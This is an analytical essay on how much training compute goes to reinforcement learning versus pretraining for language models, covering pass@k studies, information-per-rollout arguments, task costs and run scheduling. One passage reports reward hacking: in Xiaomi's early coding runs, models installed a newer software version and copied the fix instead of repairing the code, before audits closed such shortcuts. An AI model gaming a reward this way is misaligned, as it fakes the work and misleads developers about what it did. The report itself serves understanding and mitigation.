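Researchers usually test this by giving the model many tries at each problem. A model that solves a problem on 10% of its tries (pass@1) has an 81% chance of solving it at least once in sixteen tries (pass@16). If RL raises the success rate to 90%, pass@1 rises by 80 percentage points, but pass@16 can rise by only about 19. If RL lets the model solve a problem it could never solve before, both measures rise.

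Yang Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that RL mainly sharpens existing abilities, because base models matched or beat their RL-trained versions when both had enough tries. The survey *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that RL has left the limits of base models largely in place, since models learn only from their own attempts, have a vast number of possible actions and rarely receive a reward.

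Later results depend on the task and on what happened before RL:

| Study | Conditions | Success over many tries after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Chess, larger models, RL after fine-tuning | About the same, sometimes lower |
| Bansal and colleagues | Grade-school mathematics, RL after fine-tuning | Lower |
| Bansal and colleagues | Grade-school mathematics, RL straight after pretraining | Higher |
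| Zhang and colleagues | Problems like those in pretraining | About the same |
| Zhang and colleagues | Harder problems, after RL on ones just beyond pretraining | Higher |

The second and third rows come from the same base model, so fine-tuning seems to cause at least some of the sharpening. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned all their models before RL, which may be one reason pass@16 barely rose.

Their chess models also show that RL can do both. On easy puzzles, it mostly strengthened good moves that were already likely. On hard ones, it sometimes promoted correct moves whose probability had been below 5%, but it also strengthened wrong moves.

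Zhang and colleagues tested what this means for a fixed budget in a small experiment, though they divided the compute between mid-training and RL rather than between pretraining and RL. The best division depended on the difficulty of the target task. Giving RL 20% of the compute produced the best pass@1 on problems slightly harder than those in pretraining, while giving it 80% worked better on much harder problems.

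There is stronger evidence that RL gives models new abilities when they act as agents. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. Some questions needed two searches, with the second depending on what the first found. Given 64 tries at each, the base model solved 77 of 100 such questions and the RL-trained model solved 81. A model trained instead to imitate worked examples of the same training questions solved 73.

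The gain from RL is small. The RL-trained model solved five questions that the base model missed, and missed one that the base model solved. A split this uneven would happen by chance about one time in five. On mathematics problems without the tool, each model solved three that the other missed.

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found a more consistent advantage for RL on four kinds of multi-turn task, including coding and database queries. The RL-trained models beat the base models even when both had many tries. But the advantage shrank when the models could take only a few turns, and on some tasks it disappeared or reversed.

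To find out why, they put the base and RL-trained models in the same situations and compared their next actions. They found that RL had mainly taught the model to recover from errors. On coding tasks, the RL-trained model made the better choice only 46.8% of the time, but this rose to 67.3% when they inserted a mistake just before the comparison. After such a mistake, the RL-trained model finished 38.5% of the tasks, compared with 22.9% for the base model.

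Learning to recover from mistakes can greatly raise a model's success rate on long tasks. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and a model has a 10% chance of making a mistake at each step. If any mistake ruins the attempt, the model succeeds 0.5% of the time. If it learns to recover from 70% of its mistakes, each step has only a 3% chance of ruining the attempt, and the model succeeds 22% of the time. It still makes mistakes just as often, but its chance of succeeding at least once in sixteen tries rises from 8% to 98%, so greater reliability is hard to tell apart from a new ability on a long enough task.

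Cursor saw something similar with Composer 2, whose average score and best score over several tries both rose throughout RL on coding tasks. RL may therefore add more on long agentic tasks than on chess puzzles or short mathematics problems, which would make $b$ higher there. How much higher is unknown, because none of these studies varied pretraining and RL compute together on agentic tasks. The gains Zhu and colleagues found also depend on giving the model enough turns to recover, which makes each rollout use more compute.

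## Does reinforcement learning learn too little per token to deserve most of the compute?

Longer rollouts give a model more chances to recover from its mistakes, but a pass-or-fail reward carries no more information about a ten-hour attempt than about a ten-second one. Building on this, Toby Ord argues in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that RL gives a model far less to learn from per unit of compute than pretraining does, and that the gap will widen as tasks get longer.

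### One bit per rollout

Ord measures information in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a model passes a task with probability $p$, the result carries

$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. That is 1 bit at a 50% pass rate, 0.47 at 10% or 90%, and 0.08 at 1% or 99%. A pass-or-fail reward therefore carries at most one bit, however long the rollout was.

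In pretraining, every token carries information. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits. Accounting for how common each token is lowers this to about 11 bits, and using the preceding text lowers it further. Ord estimates about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining.

The last column below compares the two stages per FLOP, using $6N$ for a pretraining token and $8N$ for an RL token.

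| Rollout length | Most bits per RL token | Bits per FLOP in pretraining, relative to RL |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 0.0001 | 40,000 times as many |
| 100,000 tokens | 0.00001 | 400,000 times as many |
| 1 million tokens | 0.000001 | 4 million times as many |

By this measure, a million-token rollout is worth a third of one pretraining token.

Ord checks the 3-bit figure against GPT-4, which he assumes has about a trillion parameters and was trained on 10 trillion tokens. At 30 bits per parameter, the model could store 3 bits per token. This is a weak check, since models probably don't use all of that capacity. Xiaomi stores much of MiMo-V2.6 at 4 bits per parameter, which would leave room for only 0.4 bits per token. But even at 0.4 bits, pretraining would get over 500,000 times as much information per FLOP as RL with million-token rollouts.

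### Why so few bits can matter

MiMo-V2.6-Pro's RL run contained about 750,000 rollouts. At one bit per rollout, the rewards would total 94 kilobytes. The model's 30 trillion pretraining tokens, at 3 bits each, come to about 11 terabytes, or 120 million times as much. Xiaomi also graded quality, so the rewards carried somewhat more than one bit each, but not nearly enough to close that gap. Yet the model's score on a hard software benchmark rose by 14 points during the RL run.

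The number of bits in a lesson is a poor measure of how useful it is. A model that already knows a thousand ways to approach a bug needs only 10 bits to single out the best one, since $2^{10}$ is about a thousand. But the model first had to learn those approaches in pretraining. This fits the evidence that RL often strengthens abilities a model already has.

Ord similarly notes that a reward always concerns a task the developer cares about, while much of the information in pretraining text, such as the exact wording of a hasty online comment, is worth little. He also notes that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, because it may not learn all the information it receives in either pretraining or reinforcement learning.

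Ord thinks RL succeeds because it teaches narrow skills deeply. DeepMind's game-playing systems became far better than people at Go or at single Atari games, but training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another. Pretraining, by contrast, covers thousands of subjects that nobody individually chose. He therefore expects RL-trained models to improve a lot on the tasks developers pick and less on everything else.

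MiMo can't be used to test this, because Xiaomi trained it on the same broad kinds of task that the published benchmarks cover. But if Ord is right that skills don't transfer, a developer needs separate RL tasks for each skill it wants to sell, and RL's total compute grows with the number of skills. That is nearly the opposite of what his argument seems to suggest about compute.

### The slopes in OpenAI's charts

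Ord's second argument is based on measurements. *How Well Does RL Scale?*, posted in October 2025, compares the two panels of the chart that OpenAI published with o1. One panel shows AIME scores rising with RL compute, and the other shows them rising with inference compute, which is the compute the finished model uses to answer. Both horizontal axes are logarithmic and cover about a hundredfold range.

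| Chart | Increase in compute | AIME score | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, inference | 100 times | 20% to 80% | 30 |
| o1, RL | 100 times | 33% to 66% | 16.5 |
| o1 and o3, RL | 10,000 times | 26% to 88% | 15.5 |

RL's slope is roughly half that of inference, so the same gain takes about twice as many tenfold increases. Raising the score by 60 points takes two tenfold increases in inference compute. At 15 points per tenfold increase, it takes four in RL:

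$$10^{60/15} = 10{,}000$$

Small differences in reading the chart change the result a lot. With the 16.5 points in the table, the answer is about 4,300 instead of 10,000. If each end of the RL line is off by two points, the answer could be anywhere from 1,800 to 14,000. A straight line also isn't quite right, because scores can't rise above 100%, and fitting an S-shaped curve to the two o1 panels gives about 11,000. For this one benchmark, 10,000 is a reasonable order-of-magnitude estimate.

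Ord also cites later models. o3 needed about a third as many tokens as o1 to reach the same scores, and GPT-5 needed about a third as many as o3. The first comparison fits his rule, since o3 was trained with ten times as much RL compute as o1. The second is weaker support because OpenAI has not said how much RL compute it used to train GPT-5, and Ord infers another tenfold increase from the pattern he is trying to confirm.

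To compare RL with pretraining, Ord uses earlier estimates that 100 times more training compute improves performance about as much as 1,000 times more inference compute. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* gives nearly the same estimate. If RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same gain, matching 100 times more pretraining compute takes about a million times more RL compute.

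That sounds hopeless for RL, but it implies a fairly large RL share. On these figures, a tenfold increase in RL adds a third as many points as a tenfold increase in pretraining. Under the equal-returns rule, where the best RL share is $b/(a+b)$, RL should then get

$$\frac{1/3}{1+1/3} = 25\%$$

of the compute. So Ord's own numbers rule out an RL majority, as long as returns stay logarithmic, but they support a share far above the 0.4% of FLOP in MiMo's ratio.

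### Was cheap RL scaling nearly over?

Ord's main conclusion is that scaling RL adds little to the total cost of training while RL is a small part of it, but once RL matches pretraining, ten times more RL makes the total 5.5 times as large. He estimated that RL had grown about a millionfold by late 2025 while at most doubling the cost of training, and he considered another millionfold increase out of the question. He wrote that one more tenfold increase would be "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

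Ord softened this slightly within weeks. The October version of *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* ended by suggesting that developers may have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence. Ord later agreed that this came across more strongly than he had intended, and in the November version he wrote that they "may be losing" that ability. The November version also allows for "another jump or two" from 10 or 100 times more RL.

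The smaller RL is relative to pretraining, the further it can scale without adding much to the total compute or cost of training. Ord relied on an xAI chart that appears to show RL matching pretraining for Grok 4, and he thought other leading companies were not far behind. But xAI's comparison may have been in GPU-hours, which would make RL's share of FLOP much smaller. For MiMo-V2.6-Pro, a hundredfold increase in RL would add about 40% to training FLOP, but it would multiply the training bill by about 14 if RL costs 15% as much as pretraining.

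The evidence since then doesn't settle the question. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 improved on Fable 5 with almost no change in pretraining loss, so something after pretraining was still producing gains in 2026. Meanwhile, OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling much faster. This would be expected if developers had found RL getting expensive, but there are other possible explanations.

### Inefficiency alone doesn't flatten the curve

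Ord presents RL's low information per token as a reason for its shallow slope. There is a gap in this reasoning. Suppose a tenfold increase in RL compute adds $b$ points, and RL wastes all but one part in $k$ of its compute. The score is then

$$b\log_{10}\frac{C}{k} = b\log_{10}C - b\log_{10}k$$

The waste lowers the whole curve without changing its slope, just as rollouts that use more compute do in the logarithmic model. The curve would flatten only if RL became less efficient as training went on.

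Ord accepted this objection, saying he had meant a looser connection between his two arguments. He then suggested that lengthening rollouts could account for part of the gap. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses lengthened fairly steadily during training. If length grows in proportion to the number of rollouts so far, total compute grows with the square of that number. A hundred times more compute then allows only ten times more rollouts, which halves the slope. More generally, if length grows as the $m$-th power of the number of rollouts, the slope falls by a factor of $m+1$.

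This would explain a factor of two out of the threefold difference between RL and pretraining. The explanation assumes that a long rollout teaches no more than a short one, which is probably too pessimistic, since longer rollouts also solve harder problems. It also means that developers can recover some of the slope. Part of the growth in R1-Zero's response length may have come from a flaw in its training formula, and length penalties limit growth that brings little benefit. If developers recovered the full factor of two, RL's best share under the equal-returns rule would rise from 25% to 40%.

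A shortage of good tasks can also flatten the curve, because a model that sees the same problems too often learns things that don't help on new ones. When RL was cheap, developers could multiply its compute more easily than their supply of tasks. As RL gets more expensive, spending on better tasks becomes relatively attractive, which should restore some of the lost slope.

### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI replied to Ord in February 2026, pointing out that he was reading slopes from a few data points on charts with no numbers on the compute axis. The missing numbers are a weaker objection than the few data points, because Ord's November version includes a copy of the o1 chart with relative compute marked, which confirms the hundredfold range. But nearly all his RL evidence still comes from one company's models on one mathematics competition.

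In the stronger part of its reply, Epoch AI argues that better algorithms can change the slope. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the final RL method had more than twice the slope of ordinary GRPO. Those runs were much smaller than OpenAI's, so the same improvement might not appear at o3's scale. Still, OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small part of the cost, so there was probably room for improvement.

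Doubling RL's slope would again give a best share of 40%, if pretraining stayed the same. Adding the gain from controlling length would take RL's share past half, but the two gains may overlap, since better algorithms also control length. Pretraining algorithms are also improving, and only RL's improvement relative to pretraining affects the share.

Ord and Epoch AI agree that when a model can already solve a task by thinking longer, inference is often the cheaper way to improve. RL also makes new tasks possible, largely by teaching the model to use long outputs productively. In Ord's example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly better than its presumed base model at equal output length, and gained much more from reasoning about 30 times as long. Ord therefore replied to critics that RL doesn't replace inference spending, because users must pay for the longer reasoning every time.

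That is a good point about the cost of using models, but a developer deciding how much to train has to count both gains, because the extra tokens would have been far less useful without RL. METR (2026) sees some reason to believe that new models can reach scores an earlier model could hardly have reached however much was spent. Where that is true, there is no exchange rate between RL and inference, and Ord's 10,000 doesn't apply.

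The cost to users may not stay high either. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 at first would cost $500 two years later. Part of the fall comes from small models trained to imitate large ones, which may do better on benchmarks than in real work. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two possible causes of rising inference bills. Models may be doing larger tasks, which would also cost more to give to a person, or they may be using more compute relative to the human cost of the same task. Only the second makes AI less competitive with human labour.

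### Finding the step that mattered

Besides providing few bits, a long rollout makes it hard to work out which actions deserve credit or blame, a problem researchers call credit assignment. GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so it doesn't separate useful actions from harmful ones within that rollout.

Suppose one choice in a long coding task raises the chance of success from 50% to 52%. If half the rollouts make that choice, it takes about 10,000 rollouts to distinguish the difference from chance at two standard errors. Training improves many choices from the same rollouts, so it doesn't need a separate 10,000 for each one. But halving the effect of a choice quadruples the number needed, and in a longer task each choice tends to matter less. In Cursor's example, a single call to a missing tool among hundreds of valid calls hardly changes the final reward.

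**Step-level rewards** score parts of the rollout separately. If a grader could give up to one bit on each of 100 steps in a million-token rollout, the rollout would carry as many bits per token as a 10,000-token rollout with a single reward. Xiaomi uses a limited version for badly formatted output and faulty tool calls, which a program can detect. In a successful rollout, the flagged tokens get no credit. In a failed one, they get a larger penalty than the rest. For example, a multiplier of 2 turns an advantage of −0.58 into −1.16. Xiaomi then adjusts the advantages of the other tokens so that the total stays about the same.

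Most steps are harder to judge than a malformed tool call. Reading a file that seems irrelevant may waste time or may be the start of the solution. A model rewarded for steps that look productive can also learn to produce more of them without finishing the task.

**Comparative grading** gets more information from whole rollouts by comparing them. If eight of 16 attempts pass, their order from best to worst can carry up to 15 bits ($\log_2 8!$), nearly as many as the 16 pass-or-fail results. For tasks that MiMo usually solves, Xiaomi has an agent study several earlier attempts and write task-specific criteria. The reward is then

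$$R = R_{\text{test}} \times S_{\text{solution}} \times S_{\text{behaviour}}$$

If one passing rollout has quality scores of 0.9 and 0.8 and another has scores of 0.5 and 0.6, multiplying each pair gives rewards of 0.72 and 0.30. Because these rewards differ, the model can learn from a group in which every rollout passes, which ordinary GRPO would have to discard. A rollout that fails the test still earns zero. Every token in a rollout gets the same reward, so the reward doesn't identify which steps were good.

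Cursor trained Composer 2.5 with **hints that locate errors**. It inserted a hint, such as a list of the available tools, into a rollout at the point of error, and used the model with the hint as the teacher for the same model without it.

Suppose that without the hint the model gives 60% to the missing tool, 30% to the right one and 10% to others, and that with the hint it gives 2%, 90% and 8%. A common measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

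$$D = \sum_v p_{\text{student}}(v)\,\log_2\frac{p_{\text{student}}(v)}{p_{\text{teacher}}(v)} \approx 2.5 \text{ bits}$$

The update targets the wrong token and favours the correct replacement, without further rollouts to identify either. But writing the hint requires recognising the mistake, so the method suits local faults better than a poor plan whose effects appear hours later.

### When distillation adds to RL and when it replaces it

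Cursor's hints are a small-scale use of on-policy distillation. In the full version, with a separate teacher that has $M$ active parameters, the cost per token in FLOP is about

$$2N + 2M + 6N$$

for generation, the teacher's pass and training. With a teacher of equal size, that is $10N$, a quarter more than RL. The saving comes from needing far fewer rollouts, because there is something to learn at nearly every token.

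Whether distillation increases or reduces RL compute depends on the source of the teacher model's knowledge. Cursor used the same model, given a hint, as the teacher and kept the ordinary reward for the full rollout. Distillation corrected local errors while RL improved overall success, so each rollout became more valuable.

If a teacher model learned its skills through RL, a student model can copy them without repeating the search. Suppose a developer makes three sizes of model, and RL takes 40 units of compute for each, or 120 in total. If it runs RL only on the largest and distills the other two for 5 units each, RL falls to 40 units and distillation takes 10. The two smaller models would then have no RL of their own but would still depend on the largest model's RL.

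A developer at the frontier has less to copy. A student model can combine the strengths of several specialist models, as MiMo and DeepSeek V4 do, but someone must first train specialists that can do something new. Distillation therefore seems likely to replace RL mostly in smaller models and in those catching up, while leading developers still need RL to search for new capabilities.

The effect on the best RL share also depends on whether the extra signal grows with the length of the rollout.

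| Method | What it scores | Does the signal grow with length? |
|---|---|---|
| Comparative grading | Whole rollouts | Little |
| Step-level rewards | Each step the grader can judge | Yes |
| Hints at errors | Turns with a recognisable mistake | Yes, if longer rollouts contain more of them |
| On-policy distillation | Every token the student writes | Yes |

Making every rollout twice as informative shifts the RL curve without changing its slope, so it improves the model but gives little reason to change how compute is divided between RL and other training. The slope rises if a method's signal grows in proportion to rollout length, because RL then doesn't become less efficient as tasks get longer. That justifies giving RL a larger share of compute. On-policy distillation does this best, but it counts as RL only under a broad definition.

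### Do training rollouts need to be as long as real tasks?

Even these methods might not make full-length training on very long tasks affordable. AISI's *More compute, more capability* finds that an agent needs about five to ten times as many tokens for a task that takes a skilled person ten times as long. It needs thousands of tokens for a minute of human work, millions for an hour and billions for a week.

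At $8N$ per token, a billion-token rollout of MiMo-V2.6-Pro would need about $3.4 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP. At that rate, 1,400 groups of 16 such rollouts would use as much compute as pretraining, and their pass-or-fail rewards would total less than 3 kilobytes. These figures probably overstate the compute, since an agent's token count can include the same text many times, but they show why nobody would want to teach week-long work mainly through week-long rollouts.

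Developers may not have to train models with as much compute per task as the models will later use. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, published in November by the research organisation Forethought, Tillman (2026) distinguishes models that benefit from extra compute only up to the amount they used per task in training from models that keep improving beyond it. He calls the ability to keep improving compute extrapolation. A model trained on reasoning of up to 100,000 tokens has this ability if it performs better with a million tokens than with 100,000.

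Tillman defines the training level $N_{99}$ so that 99% of training compute goes to tasks that use no more than $N_{99}$ each, which keeps a few unusual tasks from setting the limit. He describes extrapolation by its ceiling, which is the multiple of $N_{99}$ at which scores stop rising, and its slope, which is how fast scores rise above $N_{99}$ relative to the trend below it. If scores rose by 10 points per tenfold increase below $N_{99}$, a slope of 0.5 would mean 5 points per tenfold increase above it.

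The definition doesn't fully solve the problem of unusual tasks. In Tillman's example, one task uses 10,000 times as much compute as each of the others. In a run with 100,000 ordinary tasks, that single task would use 9% of the compute and determine $N_{99}$ by itself.

Tillman thinks o1 and R1 could not usefully reason for longer than they had in training, and that companies began to master this only in the past year, perhaps only in some domains. He expects it to work best where a model can recognise small amounts of progress, as in mathematics and cybersecurity. Teams of agents and better handling of long contexts should let models go further beyond their training lengths.

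AISI's results support the same conclusion. About 8% of its narrower cybersecurity tasks needed more than 10 million tokens, and the latest models kept improving beyond 100 million. When the limit was raised from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of tasks that the best models could complete 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours of human work to 14. But on HealthBench, a medical benchmark where agents get little feedback on their work, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget.

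These budgets are far larger than Xiaomi's training rollouts. But AISI tested models from other companies, which keep their training lengths secret and may already train on much longer tasks. Rollouts with summaries or subagents can also use far more tokens than fit in one context. So the results show that some models can use budgets this large, but not how far the budgets exceed what those models were trained on.

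MIRI found that performance levelled off beyond some number of tokens in every release period it examined, which is a reason for caution. This is compatible with the earlier finding if newer models level off at higher token counts. MIRI also found that models with more training compute scored higher at any inference budget, so extra thinking time didn't remove the need for training.

If extrapolation is strong and general, models could learn to perform longer tasks without more RL compute. By the earlier attention estimate for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, a million-token rollout takes about 28 times as much compute as one of 130,000 tokens. A developer that could train on the shorter rollouts and still get good million-token performance would avoid most of that compute. It might use the saved compute to run more rollouts, but longer tasks would not require it to. Where progress is hard to recognise and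 extrapolation fails, developers would still have to choose between training on long rollouts and finding a better teacher.

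## How far and how fast can RL's share grow?

Longer rollouts let developers use more RL compute, but developers also need chips, good tasks and time. OpenAI released o3 four months after o1 and trained it with ten times as much RL compute. In May 2025, Epoch AI forecast that if developers kept multiplying RL compute by ten every few months, it would match the total compute of the largest training runs "perhaps within a year". After that, RL compute could grow only as fast as the compute for those runs, which was rising about fourfold a year.

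### Why such fast growth has to end

Suppose a developer's RL compute starts at 1% of its pretraining compute and grows tenfold every four months, while its compute budget for final training runs grows fourfold a year.

| Month | Total budget | RL | Left for pretraining | RL share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101 | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| 4 | 160 | 10 | 150 | 6% |
| 8 | 254 | 100 | 154 | 39% |
| 10 | 321 | 316 | 5 | 99% |
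| 12 | 404 | 1,000 | None | Impossible |

RL's share is still tiny after four months, but if its growth didn't slow, RL would take almost the whole budget two months after reaching 39%. The developer has to slow RL's growth at some point. If it does so at 39%, and RL then grows fourfold a year like the rest of the budget, RL's share stays at 39%. So Epoch AI's argument shows that RL's growth must slow, but not that RL will take most of the compute.

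The time RL would take to catch up is not very sensitive to its starting point. Epoch AI started from its estimate of $6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1's RL, which was much too high. If the largest runs used $10^{26}$ FLOP at the start, RL that began at Epoch AI's estimate and grew tenfold every four months would catch up in about 11 months. Starting from the corrected range for R1-Zero, which is 9 to 150 times lower, it would take 16 to 22 months.

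A lower growth rate for RL makes a much bigger difference. If RL compute grows tenfold a year and pretraining compute fourfold, the ratio of RL to pretraining grows only 2.5-fold a year, and RL takes five years to go from 1% of pretraining compute to parity.

RL can also exceed the fourfold limit for a while. Anthropic's spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of almost $40 billion, and OpenAI's has grown about threefold a year, according to You. Final training runs take a small part of such budgets, so a company could temporarily increase RL faster than its total compute by taking chips from experiments or from serving customers.

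### Do larger models favour RL?

Every RL token takes more compute in a larger model, so it might seem that RL's share should rise with model size. But pretraining usually grows faster. Developers tend to train larger models on more text, and if they use $k$ tokens per active parameter, pretraining takes $6N \times kN = 6kN^2$ FLOP. With $T$ RL tokens at $8N$ each, the RL-to-pretraining ratio is

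$$\frac{8NT}{6kN^2} = \frac{4T}{3kN}$$

If $T$ stays the same, doubling the size of the model halves the ratio. If Xiaomi trained a version of MiMo-V2.6-Pro with three times the active parameters on three times as much text, pretraining compute would rise ninefold. RL compute on the same 82 billion tokens would only triple, so the ratio would fall from 0.36% to 0.12%. Parity would take 67.5 trillion RL tokens instead of 22.5 trillion.

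This result depends on pretraining data growing with the model. If a developer has used all the good text it can find, pretraining and RL compute both grow in proportion to $N$, so model size doesn't affect their ratio. A larger model doesn't by itself raise RL's share of FLOP in either case.

RL's share can differ when measured in GPU-hours, because large models generate text slowly on chips with too little memory. Nesov argues that speed depends on the total memory of a "scale-up world", a group of chips connected closely enough to run a model together. The smallest group of Google's Ironwood chips has about 50 terabytes, while Nvidia's eight-chip servers have at most 1.4 terabytes. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would fill one of these Nvidia servers even at 4 bits each, leaving no room for the caches that long rollouts need.

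According to a reply to Nesov, DeepSeek served V3 from 320 GPUs across 40 servers, so good engineering can get around part of this limit. Still, a developer that runs RL on a very large model with older chips will probably use more GPU-hours per FLOP than one with newer systems. Its RL share would look larger in GPU-hours even though the model learned no more.

### How many good tasks would RL need?

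The number of RL tokens is the number of tasks times the rollouts per task times the tokens per rollout. The table below shows how many tasks MiMo-V2.6-Pro would need to reach parity, excluding attention compute. Xiaomi used 16 rollouts per task. Cheng and colleagues found gains up to about 512 rollouts per problem, though with small models and short problems.

| Tokens per rollout | Tasks at 16 rollouts each | Tasks at 512 rollouts each |
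|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 141 million | 4.4 million |
| 130,000 | 10.8 million | 338,000 |
| 1 million | 1.4 million | 44,000 |

Xiaomi's 30 steps used about 47,000 groups of rollouts. DeepSeek trained V3.2 on 24,667 coding tasks taken from GitHub, according to SemiAnalysis. Researchers on SWE-rebench, a public project, started with 450,000 proposed code changes and ended up with 21,336 usable tasks, a yield of under 5%. Parity would take millions of tasks with short rollouts but only about twice DeepSeek's number with million-token rollouts, so longer rollouts make a shortage of tasks less of an obstacle.

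The tasks also have to be the right difficulty for the model. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI in early 2026, interviewed 18 people at companies that build RL environments and at laboratories that use them. Several wanted the model to succeed on at least 2–3% of attempts, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One described dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. As the model improves, some tasks therefore become too easy to be useful, while others that it could never solve before become useful.

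Hard tasks also take a lot of compute to learn from. If a model succeeds 2% of the time, a group of 16 rollouts has only a 28% chance of containing at least one success. That chance rises to 73% with 64 rollouts and 92% with 128. A developer that moves to harder tasks may need larger groups as well as longer rollouts, and both raise RL's compute.

### What tasks and environments cost

Most of Barber and Denain's interviewees put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000, with $20,000 possible but rare. A copy of a website for agents to practise on costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost around $300,000. One environment can support hundreds of tasks. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive rights.

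At those prices, the 338,000 tasks in the table would cost $68 million to $676 million, far more than pretraining MiMo-V2.6-Pro. Xiaomi avoided most of this cost by having models build tasks from public code, requests from its own employees and existing software. For cybersecurity tasks, it used OSS-Fuzz, a public collection of tens of thousands of confirmed bugs.

How much a developer should pay for a task depends on how much compute it will spend on it. In Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, the calculation for a near-future task goes like this:

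$$500{,}000 \text{ tokens} \times 64 \text{ rollouts} \times \$15 \text{ per million} = \$480$$

Using the task in five runs brings the total to $2,400, so saving a few hundred dollars on a worse task would be wasteful. The three work at Mechanize, which sells RL tasks, so they have an interest in this conclusion. Xiaomi's run cost only about $56 per group of 16 rollouts. At that price, paying $2,000 for a task makes little sense unless the developer can reuse it many times. As models and rollouts get bigger, compute per task rises and expensive tasks become easier to justify.

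Total spending is growing, but the figures measure different things:

- The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on RL environments in the following year. Barber and Denain compare this with a projected $19 billion for OpenAI's R&D compute in 2026.
- In July 2026, 许, in *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, reported an estimate from SemiAnalysis that the leading laboratories' data budgets would exceed $10 billion that year. Some software engineering tasks now cost over $10,000.
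- Mercor, which hires experts to produce training data, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build foundation models, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂*.
- China's six largest laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data vendors, a Forbes estimate that EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* repeats. Nobody has published a separate figure for environments.

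The last three figures include other training data as well as RL tasks. Even the $10 billion for all the laboratories together is about what Anthropic spent on compute in one quarter, so the cost of tasks is unlikely to stop the richest companies from expanding RL.

Barber and Denain's interviewees saw maintaining quality while producing more tasks as the main bottleneck, because experts are easier to find than to manage and check. According to 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), Chinese buyers pay 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $150 to $440) for each record of user behaviour, and they now test whether a purchase improves their models and blacklist vendors whose data is poor. Even in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, 59.4% of 138 problems checked had substantial flaws, and OpenAI stopped using the benchmark.

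Flawed tasks do more damage as RL grows, because the model has more chances to find a way to earn the reward without doing the work. In Xiaomi's early coding runs, models installed a newer version of the software they were meant to repair and copied the fix. Xiaomi had an agent look for such shortcuts, closed the ones it found, and repeated this until the agent found no more. Confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of rollouts during the final run, though that figure includes only cheating that Xiaomi's audits could detect.

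Agents can now do much of this work. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes agents speeding up every part of RL, starting with interviews of the human experts. If agents can also check the tasks reliably, the supply of tasks could grow quickly. That would remove one of the strongest reasons to expect RL's share to level off.

### How many steps fit into three months?

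RL steps must run in sequence because each one uses rollouts from a model improved by the previous steps. More chips can produce more rollouts at once, but they can't make a ten-hour task finish in one hour. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Dylan Patel and AJ, 2025) noted that computer-use tasks often last several hours and that longer tasks slow down every iteration.

A 90-day run has 2,160 hours. If each step waits for a new batch of rollouts that takes $h$ hours, the run has at most $2{,}160/h$ steps, even if updates take no time. The last column shows how many tokens each step would need for MiMo-V2.6-Pro to reach parity by the end of the run.

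| Time per step | Steps in 90 days | RL tokens per step for parity |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 12,960 | 1.7 billion |
| 1 hour | 2,160 | 10 billion |
| 4.8 hours (roughly Xiaomi's pace) | 450 | 50 billion |
| 10 hours | 216 | 104 billion |
| 24 hours | 90 | 250 billion |

Xiaomi used 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens per step. Reaching parity in three months would take batches about 14 to 19 times as large at Xiaomi's pace, or 28 to 39 times as large if each step took ten hours.

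The time limit therefore restricts the number of updates more than the amount of compute. A developer can use more compute by making each batch bigger, but the model learns less from each rollout when batches are very large. Beyond some batch size, extra RL compute would improve the model less than extra pretraining would. Nobody has published what that size is for long agentic tasks. A few hundred steps may be enough, since MiMo-V2.6-Pro gained 14 points on a software benchmark in 30 steps. R1-Zero's run had 10,400 steps, but they were much smaller.

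Asynchronous training relaxes the limit by letting updates continue while long rollouts are still running. If a ten-hour rollout may span up to four updates, the model can be updated every two and a half hours, so 90 days could hold 864 steps instead of 216. Allowing eight updates would raise that to 1,728. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, a system that generated and trained continuously, with rollouts spanning up to eight updates, learned faster than one that alternated between the two, and reached a similar performance ceiling. Those rollouts were short, however, and a ten-hour rollout contains many more decisions made by an outdated model.

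Restarts are another problem for slow tasks. Xiaomi found that collecting the first batch after a start took about 1.8 times as long as in continuous operation, because no long rollouts were already under way. It replaced the missing rollouts with stored ones from the slowest kinds of task.

Faster hardware also helps. Nesov points out that rollouts are slow on older chips, so a run of a few months has bigger batches and fewer steps. The first chips of a new generation can therefore be valuable for RL even before enough of them are online to serve customers.

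### Pretraining is growing again and getting cheaper

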